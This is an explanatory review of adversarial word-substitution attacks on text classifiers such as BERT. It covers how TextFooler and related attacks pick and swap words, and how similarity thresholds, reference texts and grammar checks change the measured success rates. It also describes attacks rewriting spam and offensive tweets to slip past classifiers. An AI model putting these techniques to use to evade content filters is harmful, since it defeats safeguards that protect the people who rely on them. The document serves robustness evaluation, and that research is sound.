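# How attack constraints and adaptive evaluation affect the measured robustness of text models

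## Background: how a text attack works and how robustness is scored

The adversarial robustness of a text model is its ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately rewords the input to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it with an automated attack, a program that takes texts the model handles correctly, makes small changes such as swapping a word for a synonym, and checks whether the answer changes. The model's accuracy under attack is the share of texts it still gets right afterwards. Most of this work concerns models that classify text.

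### Text classifiers and word embeddings

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels and computes a confidence score for each label. Two common test sets are IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and AG News, where it sorts news items into four topics. In a related task, textual entailment, the model classifies a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Attacks usually target BERT, a neural network that developers train on large amounts of general text and then tune for a specific task.

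A neural network calculates with numbers, so it first looks up each word (or piece of a word) in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called the word's embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, even if their meanings differ. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in its baseline classifier, since both adjectives can describe the same nouns. Many attacks that need synonyms therefore use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

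An image's pixels are numbers, so an attacker can shift every one by an amount too small to see. In text, even the smallest change to a word produces a different word or a misspelling. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) notes that people spot altered words and characters more readily than altered pixels, and *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Whoever designs a text attack must therefore decide which visible changes are acceptable.

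### What counts as an adversarial example

Morris and colleagues define an adversarial example relative to a model $F$ and a text $x$ that it classifies correctly. An altered text $x_{adv}$ is an adversarial example if it meets the attacker's goal, $G(F, x_{adv})$, and passes every constraint $C_1(x, x_{adv}), \dots, C_n(x, x_{adv})$. The goal and the constraints are all yes-or-no tests. For a classifier, the goal is usually to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

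"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" sorts constraints into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar, and filling the line with character changes such as "5umm3r's" breaks the limit on the number of edits. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the fourth constraint, that the text should not make a reader suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the use. For example, the fourth doesn't matter for a pirated document, because the people who download it know it was altered to get past a filter and don't care.

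A common short form comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*:

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \ge \epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ is an automatic similarity score and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score the attack accepts. Such thresholds strongly affect how often an attack succeeds. Morris and colleagues cut one attack's success rate by more than 70 percentage points by tightening its constraints. The short form also assumes that a text with the same meaning keeps the same correct label. That usually holds, but a model that must tell Modern from Early Modern English should change its answer when "why" becomes "wherefore". Conversely, a seemingly small swap can change the correct label in entailment tasks. A sentence about a running kid in a red hat entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

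The definition does not specify how to find such a text. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), an open-source library that reimplements 16 published attacks, describes every attack as four interchangeable parts: a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. The transformation generates candidate changes, which may be synonyms, typing errors or words that BERT predicts for a blanked-out position, depending on the attack. The search method chooses which candidates to try and in what order.

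### TextFooler on a short review

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack has become a standard test. In one successful attack, the original text was the review "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier rated positive with 99% confidence.

The attack starts by working out which words matter to the model. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text, and records how far the confidence in the correct label $Y$ falls:

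$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word's score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. The attack then sorts the words by score and skips function words such as "by" and "the", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Suppose "perfect" ranks first. TextFooler collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings as candidate substitutes. Each must have a cosine similarity to "perfect" above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The published threshold is 0.7, but the TextAttack version uses 0.5, as does the code Jin and colleagues released, according to a comment in TextAttack's source code. The attack discards candidates that are a different part of speech and puts each remaining one into the sentence. It then uses the Universal Sentence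 Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector, to compare the sentence before and after the swap, and discards candidates that score below the sentence threshold.

TextFooler queries the model with the texts that remain. If any of them change the label, it keeps whichever of those is most similar to the original and stops. Here, the model labeled "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. If no candidate had worked, the attack would have kept the swap that most lowered the model's confidence in "positive" and moved on to the next word. If it runs out of words without changing the label, the attack fails and the model counts as correct on that text.

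Some reviews need several swaps before the model's prediction changes. The prediction for "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" flipped after "contrived" became "engineered", "situations" became "circumstances" and "totally" became "fully". On a set of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about a sixth of the words. When Jin and colleagues had it pick the same share of words at random instead of by importance, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from how TextFooler chose which words to replace.

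### The scores

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences, use four measures that most studies share:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to change each one.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example.
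- Query count is the average number of times the attack calls the model per text.

Many papers add the perturbation rate, the share of words that the attack has changed.

An attack has nothing to do on a text that the model already gets wrong, so the success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly at the start. This ties the first three measures together:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

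For an undefended BERT on AG News, Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.5% and a TextFooler success rate of 79.6%. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the attack's failure rate gives $0.945 \times 0.204$, or about 19.3%, close to the measured accuracy under attack of 19.1%. The two differ slightly because the team computed clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attack on 1,000 random texts. Their figures fit a sample in which BERT classified about 936 texts correctly before the attack and 191 after it, with the attack succeeding on the other 745.

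The two attack measures can rank models differently. In the same benchmark, a BERT trained on extra adversarial examples kept 38.6% accuracy under TextFooler, while a BERT with a defence named RanMASK kept 37.9%. But the attack's success rate was slightly lower against RanMASK (58.7% against 58.9%), because that model classified fewer texts correctly before the attack. The differences are tiny, but they show why a success rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

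Query count also needs careful interpretation because it grows with the length of the text. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler used between two and eight queries per word. Li and colleagues treat a higher count as a sign of a harder target, and TextFooler needed 317 queries per text against the undefended BERT.

### What the attacker can see

A threat model defines what the attacker wants, may change and knows. Researchers distinguish three levels of access based on what the attacker knows.

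A white-box attacker has access to the whole model, including its parameters. The attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to a small change in each input number, and use it to identify the influential words almost directly.

A score-based attacker sees only the model's outputs, including its confidence scores. TextFooler is a score-based attack that uses its deletion test in place of the gradient. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes how such attackers can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores for slightly different inputs, or try random changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class.

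A label-only attacker (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based") sees only the model's final label. Deleting one word from a review rarely changes the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the deletion test. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) instead first finds a heavily altered text that the model misclassifies, then works back towards the original while keeping the label wrong. In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that the label changes often during this process, and that the attacker can learn from each change which words matter, such as when undoing a swap restores the correct label.

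An attack with less access to the model can be more effective. Against BERT on AG News, with the same query budget for every attack, Yu and colleagues reached a success rate of 63.2% using only the model's predicted labels, while the better of two score-based attacks reached 45.8%. Both score-based attacks use evolutionary search, which needs many queries, so the budget probably lowered their success rates the most.

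Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to attackers with less access, but not the other way round. A model that scores well against TextFooler may therefore still be vulnerable to white-box attacks.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

One family of defences skips rewording altogether. Embedding-space adversarial training adds a small worst-case change to the word embeddings at each training step and teaches the model to answer correctly anyway. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the standard objective as

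$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $X$ holds the embeddings of the text $Z$, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss (a measure of the model's error), $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\epsilon$ now limits the size of the change $\delta$. The inner maximisation follows the gradient for one or more steps to find a change that hurts the model badly, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the harm. A vocabulary of 50,000 words fills only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so $X+\delta$ almost always lands where there is no word at all. For that reason Miyato and colleagues, who brought the method to text, said that they no longer intended it as a defence and offered it purely as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhu and colleagues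 drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact: an adversary that can make changes impossible in text is strictly stronger than one confined to real words. That follows only if $\epsilon$ is large enough to reach the real substitutes. A synonym whose embedding lies further away than $\epsilon$ sits outside the region the training covered, and whether the model handles it is a matter for experiment.

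### Upper and lower bounds

All these tests are meant to estimate robust accuracy, which is the share of test texts on which the model is right for every rewording that the constraints allow. Random sampling is a poor way to estimate it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. Checking every rewording is also impractical. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed at most eight substitutes per word and still counted $10^{31}$ possible rewordings of the median IMDB review.

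An attack searches only a tiny part of that space. If it finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that text. If it finds none, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a search can miss because the attack is too weak, its optimisation behaves badly, or the model hides the gradient that the attack relies on. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower it. For example, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's constraints but replaced its greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which recombines candidate texts. The success rate against BERT on film reviews rose from 91.1% to 95.0%, but the new search needed about 40 times as many queries.

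A certificate works from the other side. Jia and colleagues draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and all its allowed substitutes, then calculate, layer by layer, the range in which each of the network's internal values must lie. If the correct label wins even at the worst end of the final range, no combination of substitutions can change the answer. But the boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, and the ranges can widen as they pass through the network, so the method may fail to certify a text on which the model is in fact robust. Certified accuracy is a lower bound:

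$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The bounds can be far apart. The table shows Jia and colleagues' results for one network architecture on IMDB, with the upper bound coming from a genetic attack.

| Training | Certified accuracy (lower bound) | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly reworded texts added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
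| Designed for certification | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the model in the second row, the true figure could lie almost anywhere between zero and 35%. For the model in the third row, it is known to within one percentage point, but this precision came with a drop in clean accuracy to 81%, from 89% after standard training.

Both bounds depend on the constraints. The certificate covers only the substitution set that Jia and colleagues chose, so it doesn't cover an attacker with a longer list of synonyms. The upper bound assumes that every text the attack counts as a success keeps its correct label. If some do not, the count includes errors the model did not make, and its robust accuracy may be higher than the reported accuracy under attack.

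## Semantic-similarity thresholds

Most attacks use a similarity score and a threshold to check whether a change has kept the meaning, because people can't read every candidate text while an attack is running. Depending on the threshold, the same attack can fool the same model on nearly 90% of texts or on about 10%.

### The two usual scores

Both scores are cosine similarities. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ separated by an angle $\theta$,

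$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Vectors at right angles score 0.

The word score compares the counter-fitted embeddings of the original word and its substitute. Perfect synonyms should score 1 in this space and perfect antonyms 0, according to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021). The sentence score compares encodings of the original and altered texts, usually from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

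The word score does not depend on context, so a pair of words gets the same score in every sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "urge", which is a synonym of "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not in the film review "I highly recommend it". The sentence score does depend on context, but the unchanged words dilute the effect of the swap. TextFooler reduces this dilution by encoding only a window of 15 words around the swap. The TextAttack version skips the sentence check for texts shorter than the window, such as the review "Perfect performance by the actor".

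Some attacks measure the distance between word vectors instead of the angle. If both vectors have length 1, the two are interchangeable:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

An earlier genetic attack accepts a substitute word if its squared distance from the original is at most 0.5, equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. TextFooler's code also uses a word threshold of 0.5, but for cosine similarity, so it accepts much more distant words. Morris and colleagues traced TextFooler's higher reported success to this looser threshold rather than a better search.

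### Angular and cosine similarity

Sentence thresholds have a similar problem, because some attacks use angular similarity, which is $1 - \theta/\pi$ with the angle in radians. TextFooler's sentence threshold appears as 0.841 in some places and 0.878 in others. The two figures describe the same boundary:

$$\theta = (1 - 0.841)\,\pi \approx 0.5 \text{ radians} \approx 28.6^\circ, \qquad \cos(0.5) \approx 0.878$$

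The odd value of 0.841 comes from a slip. According to a comment in TextAttack's source code, the program that Jin and colleagues released calculates $1-\theta$, without dividing by $\pi$, and accepts anything from 0.5 upwards. The boundary therefore has three names:

| Score | Threshold at an angle of 0.5 radians |
| --- | --- |
| $1-\theta$ (TextFooler's released code) | 0.5 |
| $1-\theta/\pi$ (angular similarity) | 0.841 |
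| $\cos\theta$ (cosine similarity) | 0.878 |

Using a threshold with the wrong similarity formula changes the attack. A threshold of 0.5 in the correct angular formula allows angles of up to 90 degrees, where the cosine is zero, so almost any text passes. Treating 0.841 as a cosine threshold allows angles of up to about 33 degrees instead of 28.6.

A mix-up of this kind may have affected BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacement words. Hauser et al. and Chiang and Lee both list its threshold as a cosine of 0.936. The angular formula also gives 0.936 for an angle of 0.2 radians, whose cosine is 0.980. If 0.936 was originally an angular threshold, applying it as a cosine makes the attack looser than its designers intended.

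### Raising the thresholds until people agree

Even on the right scale, a threshold is only useful if people agree that the texts above it keep their meaning. To test this, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers rate each example. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues avoided asking how "similar" the texts were because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

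The team proposed a mean rating of 4, "agree", as the standard for a valid example. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. One successful TextFooler attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The workers often disagreed, though, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

The team then looked for similarity thresholds that people would accept. They showed workers pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and settled on a word-similarity threshold of 0.90. Keeping that fixed, they generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 examples at each. On average, workers agreed that the examples generated at 0.98 preserved the meaning. The resulting attack,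 TFAdjusted, combines TextFooler's search with these two thresholds and a grammar checker.

The mean rating of the attack's examples rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR (one-sentence film reviews) and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp (reviews of businesses). The Yelp score was just short of the team's own standard. The attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply. The table also shows the results of removing one threshold at a time. SNLI and MNLI are entailment datasets.

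| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | TFAdjusted without word threshold | TFAdjusted without sentence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The word threshold had the largest effect on attack success on every dataset. On IMDB, removing it brought the success rate back to 87.1%, slightly above the original TextFooler's, even with the 0.98 sentence threshold still in place. Removing the sentence threshold instead brought the rate back only to 45.0%. Removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points on every dataset.

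Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern with BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions and has no word-similarity threshold. Adding a threshold of just 0.5 reduced the attack's success rate on AG News from 79.43% to 20.72%.

Morris and colleagues set the 0.98 threshold using a version of BERT tuned to judge sentence similarity, but Chiang and Lee list it as a USE threshold. The encoder matters because different encoders can give the same pair of sentences quite different scores. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) ran TFAdjusted against the same RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, on one-sentence film reviews with three similarity measures. The attack's success rate was 0.3% with USE, 5.7% with BERTScore (which compares texts word by word using BERT's vectors) and 12.6% with an encoder of their own.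 The model's apparent robustness therefore depended on how the attack measured similarity.

### Which text the attack compares against

The usual definition of an adversarial example compares the altered text with the original, but Hauser and colleagues point out that TextFooler compares each new version with the one just before it. When it tries a fifth swap, both texts already contain the first four, so those no longer lower the similarity score.

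Small steps can therefore add up to a large change. Each step can turn the encoding by up to 0.5 radians, so two steps in the same direction can leave it 1 radian from the original, with a cosine of 0.54. A third such step can lower the cosine to 0.07. These are worst cases, but TextFooler changes about nine words in the average AG News item, so the encoding can drift over many steps.

Hauser and colleagues measured the effect by changing the reference text and keeping both thresholds the same. They then tried several stricter thresholds, always comparing with the original text. The table gives the attack's success rate against BERT. The Yelp sample contains only reviews shorter than 80 words.

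| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Compared with | AG News | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | None | – | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.50 | 0.878 | Previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| 0.50 | 0.878 | Original text | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | Original text | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | Original text | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | Original text | 7.51% | 11.09% |

The sentence-similarity check in the original TextFooler had very little effect. Removing it raised the attack's success rate by less than four points on AG News and less than one on Yelp. Changing the check to compare with the original text cut the success rate on AG News by 60 points, much more than all the later tightening combined.

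After the correction, the attack still succeeded on almost half the Yelp reviews, and stricter thresholds reduced this to 11%. On AG News, with a word threshold of 0.70, raising the sentence threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 roughly halved the success rate. A difference of 0.05 in a threshold can therefore change the measured success rate as much as many of the defences that researchers test.

The reference text is easy to get wrong. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original text, but the TextAttack code turns that comparison off, which matches Hauser and colleagues' account. Two studies that both report "TextFooler, USE, 0.878" could therefore have run very different attacks.

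### Antonyms, long texts and rejected synonyms

A good threshold would separate changes that keep the meaning from changes that don't. Chiang and Lee tested how well each score does this, using AG News items that TextFooler had attacked. They counted a substitute as valid if WordNet, a dictionary database, lists it as a synonym of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. They measured how well the word score separated these synonyms from several kinds of bad substitute, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

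| Kind of bad substitute | How well the word score separates it from valid synonyms |
| --- | --- |
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The word score is very good at catching antonyms, which is the purpose of counter-fitting, but it often misses synonyms for the wrong sense of a word because it doesn't take the surrounding sentence into account.

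Chiang and Lee tested sentence-similarity scores by replacing one to ten words per text with a single kind of substitute and comparing the USE encodings of the original and altered texts. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even with random common words, the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. The scores for the different kinds of substitute overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated good changes from bad. Other sentence encoders gave similar results.

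Herel and colleagues report that USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity score of 0.90, which is above TextFooler's threshold of 0.878. They attribute this to the training of such encoders, which consists largely of predicting a text from its surroundings and so gives opposites similar vectors, as in ordinary word embeddings.

Long texts make the problem worse. Suppose an encoder simply averaged the vectors of the $n$ words in a text. Replacing a word with vector $v$ by one with vector $v'$ would then move the average by

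$$\frac{v' - v}{n}$$

If an encoder simply averaged word vectors, swapping one word in a 200-word review would move the average by half a percent of the difference between the two words' vectors, however much the swap changed the review's verdict. Real encoders are more complicated, but Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores were even higher for whole texts than for 15-word windows. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore much weaker on a whole review than on a window.

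A high sentence-similarity threshold also failed to guarantee good substitutes when Hauser and colleagues compared two attacks that take their candidates from BERT. BERT-Attack accepts sentence-similarity scores as low as 0.2, while BAE requires at least 0.936. Yet people rated BAE's substitutes lower for preserving meaning, at 1.85 out of 7 against 2.55 for BERT-Attack's. The stricter threshold did make BAE far less successful on AG News, where its success rate was 14.27%, against 79.43% for BERT-Attack.

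Strict thresholds also reject good substitutes, a criticism Hauser and colleagues make of the 0.90 and 0.98 thresholds. A threshold can exclude many acceptable examples even if the average example at that threshold is acceptable. In Hauser and colleagues' survey of 400 swaps, people were much more likely to accept a swap when either score was high, so the scores are informative. But people also accepted some lower-scoring swaps, which TFAdjusted would never try.

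The substitutions that survive strict filtering are also unusual. The 0.433 in the table means that other forms of the same word tend to score higher than true synonyms, so raising the word threshold removes synonyms first. Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted's examples consist largely of changes of word form, many of them ungrammatical. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TFAdjusted changes BERT's classification of a review from negative to positive by replacing "Skip the film" with "Skip the films". This is a real failure of the model, but a low success rate for TFAdjusted mainly shows that BERT can handle changes of word form, and is much weaker evidence about how it handles ordinary synonyms.

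A loose threshold makes the model look less robust than it is, while a strict one makes it look more robust by excluding valid rewordings that might have fooled it. Human ratings can help to choose a threshold between these extremes, but they also contain errors. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, and the team had to add an explanation to the instructions.

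### Better encoders and language models as judges

If no threshold on USE works well, the obvious alternative is a better similarity score. Herel and colleagues built an encoder that averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers they trained on labelled data. This training should push texts with opposite labels apart, and "so good" and "so bad" score only 0.63 with this encoder. "So good" and "so tasty" score 0.95, although "tasty" is an unusual word for a film.

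They then used it in TextFooler and had five people judge samples of the results. On one-sentence film reviews, the raw success rate fell from 96.4% with USE to 89.0%, but the share of attacks that succeeded and kept the meaning, according to the judges, rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. On Yelp, that share rose from 7.2% to 36.7%.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the classifiers' training data included Yelp reviews and film-review sentiment, so on these two datasets the encoder had already learned the distinction the attack tries to blur. The gain was smaller on offensive tweets, from 20.4% to 30.7%. Second, the judges had to say whether two sentences had a "similar meaning", which is close to the wording Morris and colleagues had warned against.

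Many newer attacks still use the older similarity scores. *SSCAE* (2024) checks each candidate by the cosine similarity of USE encodings. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) rewrites whole sentences, and its search favours rewrites with higher BERTScores rather than applying a fixed cut-off.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, set no similarity threshold for their genetic attack and use USE only to report how similar the finished texts are. In its best result, the attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE. But it also changed almost twice as many words, and BAE had to satisfy a sentence-similarity threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a better search.

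Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, replaced the encoder with a large language model. Their attack prompts one model to explain the target's answer, plan a rewrite, carry it out and score the result's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the rewrite fails to fool the target or scores too low, the attack tries again, for up to eight rounds. In the main experiments, the same model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, was also the target.

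A language model can detect contradictions that the older similarity scores miss. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project "a complete success" with one calling it "a complete failure". USE rated the pair's similarity at 0.82 and BERTScore at 0.96, but GPT-4o rated it 1 out of 10.

The threshold also mattered less in most of their tests. Raising it from 5 to 7 changed GPT-4o's results by only a few points on three of four datasets, a small difference for samples of about 100 texts. On the fourth dataset, of false political statements, its success rate fell from 70.9% to 59.5%. Llama-3-70B's results were less stable, with its success rate on spam text messages dropping from 62.9% to 40.6%. Llama also never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, so a language model's 10-point scale may have fewer than 10 levels in practice.

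A language model used as a judge can accept texts that are very far from the original. One spam message asked the reader to call a number for "an important customer service announcement". The rewritten version said that changes to a billing process might affect the reader's subscription, and asked them to call the same number to confirm some details. USE scored the pair at 0.29, which Sultana and colleagues cite as a weakness of USE because the new text still works as spam, so its correct label hasn't changed. But the rewrite invented the billing changes, and a low score seems right if the test is whether the two messages mean the same thing. Researchers who use such a judge therefore need to state whether they require the same meaning or only the same label.

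Language models also make obvious mistakes when they judge similarity. Sultana and colleagues inspected the results by hand and found that Llama-3-70B had given high scores to spam messages that kept only fragments of the original. They also found that some rewritten news claims scored well despite containing made-up scenarios. They recommend GPT-4o as the judge, with human oversight and a carefully chosen threshold.

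GPT-4o gave the rewrites of hateful and offensive tweets an average score of 8.6 out of 10, its highest for any dataset in that comparison, and the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time. But in one published example, the attack's instructions were to remove any hateful or offensive language, and the rewrite replaced a slur with "this person". If a rewrite removes the offensive part of a tweet, a classifier that no longer labels it offensive may be right, and the attack's success rate would then include a correct answer counted as a failure.

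## Grammar, part-of-speech and naturalness checks

A text can keep its meaning and still read as though something has gone wrong with it. Many attacks therefore check the form of the altered text as well as its similarity to the original. Papers often call all such checks "naturalness", but the word covers at least four requirements:

- Part-of-speech consistency: a substitute must be the same kind of word (noun, verb, adjective) as the word it replaces.
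- Grammaticality: the altered text must not contain grammatical errors that the original lacked.
- Fluency: a language model must not find the text too surprising.
- Non-suspicion: readers must be unable to tell that someone has altered the text.

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it. For a text of $n$ words,

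$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/n}$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Higher values mean more surprising text.

A text can pass any one of these checks and fail another. The first two changes in the table are real TextFooler outputs, from Jin and colleagues and from Morris and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

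| Original | Altered | Passes | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "One man shows the ransom money to the other" | "One man testify the ransom money to the other" | Part of speech | Grammar |
| "Great character interaction" | "Gargantuan character interaction" | Grammar | Non-suspicion |
| "The children were asleep" | "The children were sleeping" | Fluency | Part of speech |
| "He and I loved this film" | "Him and I loved this film" | Non-suspicion | Grammar |

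The third change is harmless, but a part-of-speech filter rejects it for replacing an adjective with a verb. The fourth contains a mistake that people often make, so few readers would suspect that a computer made it.

### What a part-of-speech filter adds

Part-of-speech filters take little compute, and TextFooler uses one, but they can miss ungrammatical substitutions because many English words belong to more than one class. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler, their attack, had changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". "Biking" can be a noun, so the swap could have passed as one noun for another.

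There is little evidence on how much these filters contribute by themselves. The most direct test comes from *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models* (Singh, Jindal and colleagues, 2021), by a team at the bank Wells Fargo. The team attacked three small classifiers that sort complaints about financial products into four categories. They replaced up to 30% of the words and varied only the constraint. The table gives each model's accuracy.

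| Condition | Decision trees (XGBoost) | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Attack without constraints | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| Attack with part-of-speech filter | 74% | 61% | 64% |
| Attack with BERT choosing the likeliest substitute | 68% | 53% | 61% |

The filter barely changed the attack on two of the models and made it four points stronger on the third. A constraint only removes options, so it cannot strengthen an attack that always finds the best allowed text. This attack probably took the highest-ranked substitute that passed the filter, which sometimes did more damage than the one removed. The substitutes BERT chose did even more damage on all three models. The classifiers are simpler than BERT, so I would not assume the exact numbers apply to TextFooler.

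A part-of-speech filter may also be redundant when an attack has other checks. The attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) penalises text that is disfluent or dissimilar to the original. Its replacements tended to keep the original part of speech even without a filter. Without the fluency penalty, the attack tended to produce nonsense words.

### What a grammar checker finds

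LanguageTool is an open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. Morris and colleagues used it to count errors in original and altered texts. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of those from the earlier GeneticAttack.

The share depends heavily on the dataset. For TextFooler against BERT, it was 61.2% on Yelp and 52.8% on IMDB, but only 28.3% on the one-sentence reviews of MR. Long reviews usually need more swaps, and one bad swap is enough to add an error.

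Many of the errors were kinds that people rarely make. The table shows how many LanguageTool found in the originals and in 3,115 texts altered by the two attacks.

| Error | Originals | Altered texts | Example from an altered text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| Pronoun directly before an "-ing" verb | 3 | 112 | "while we wanting" |
| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
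| Wrong verb form after words such as "can't" | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares" |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does" |

The "lanky flick" was originally "a grating, emaciated flick".

Human ratings had suggested less damage to grammar. Jin and colleagues mixed original and altered texts and asked judges to score their grammar from 1 to 5. On MR, the average was 4.22 for the original texts and 4.01 for the altered ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the LanguageTool counts, because an average moves little when most texts have no new errors. But Morris and colleagues point out that the study did not clearly ask judges whether the changes had introduced errors. They recommend showing judges both versions side by side and asking that question.

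### Why removing the grammar check changed so little

TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, runs LanguageTool at every step and rejects any swap that adds a detected error. Removing this check raised the attack's success rate on IMDB only from 13.9% to 15.0%.

One possible explanation is that the two strict similarity thresholds had already removed most of the substitutions the grammar check would reject. The experiment measured only what the check adds to those thresholds, so it doesn't show how much the check would hinder the original TextFooler, whose outputs contained far more errors.

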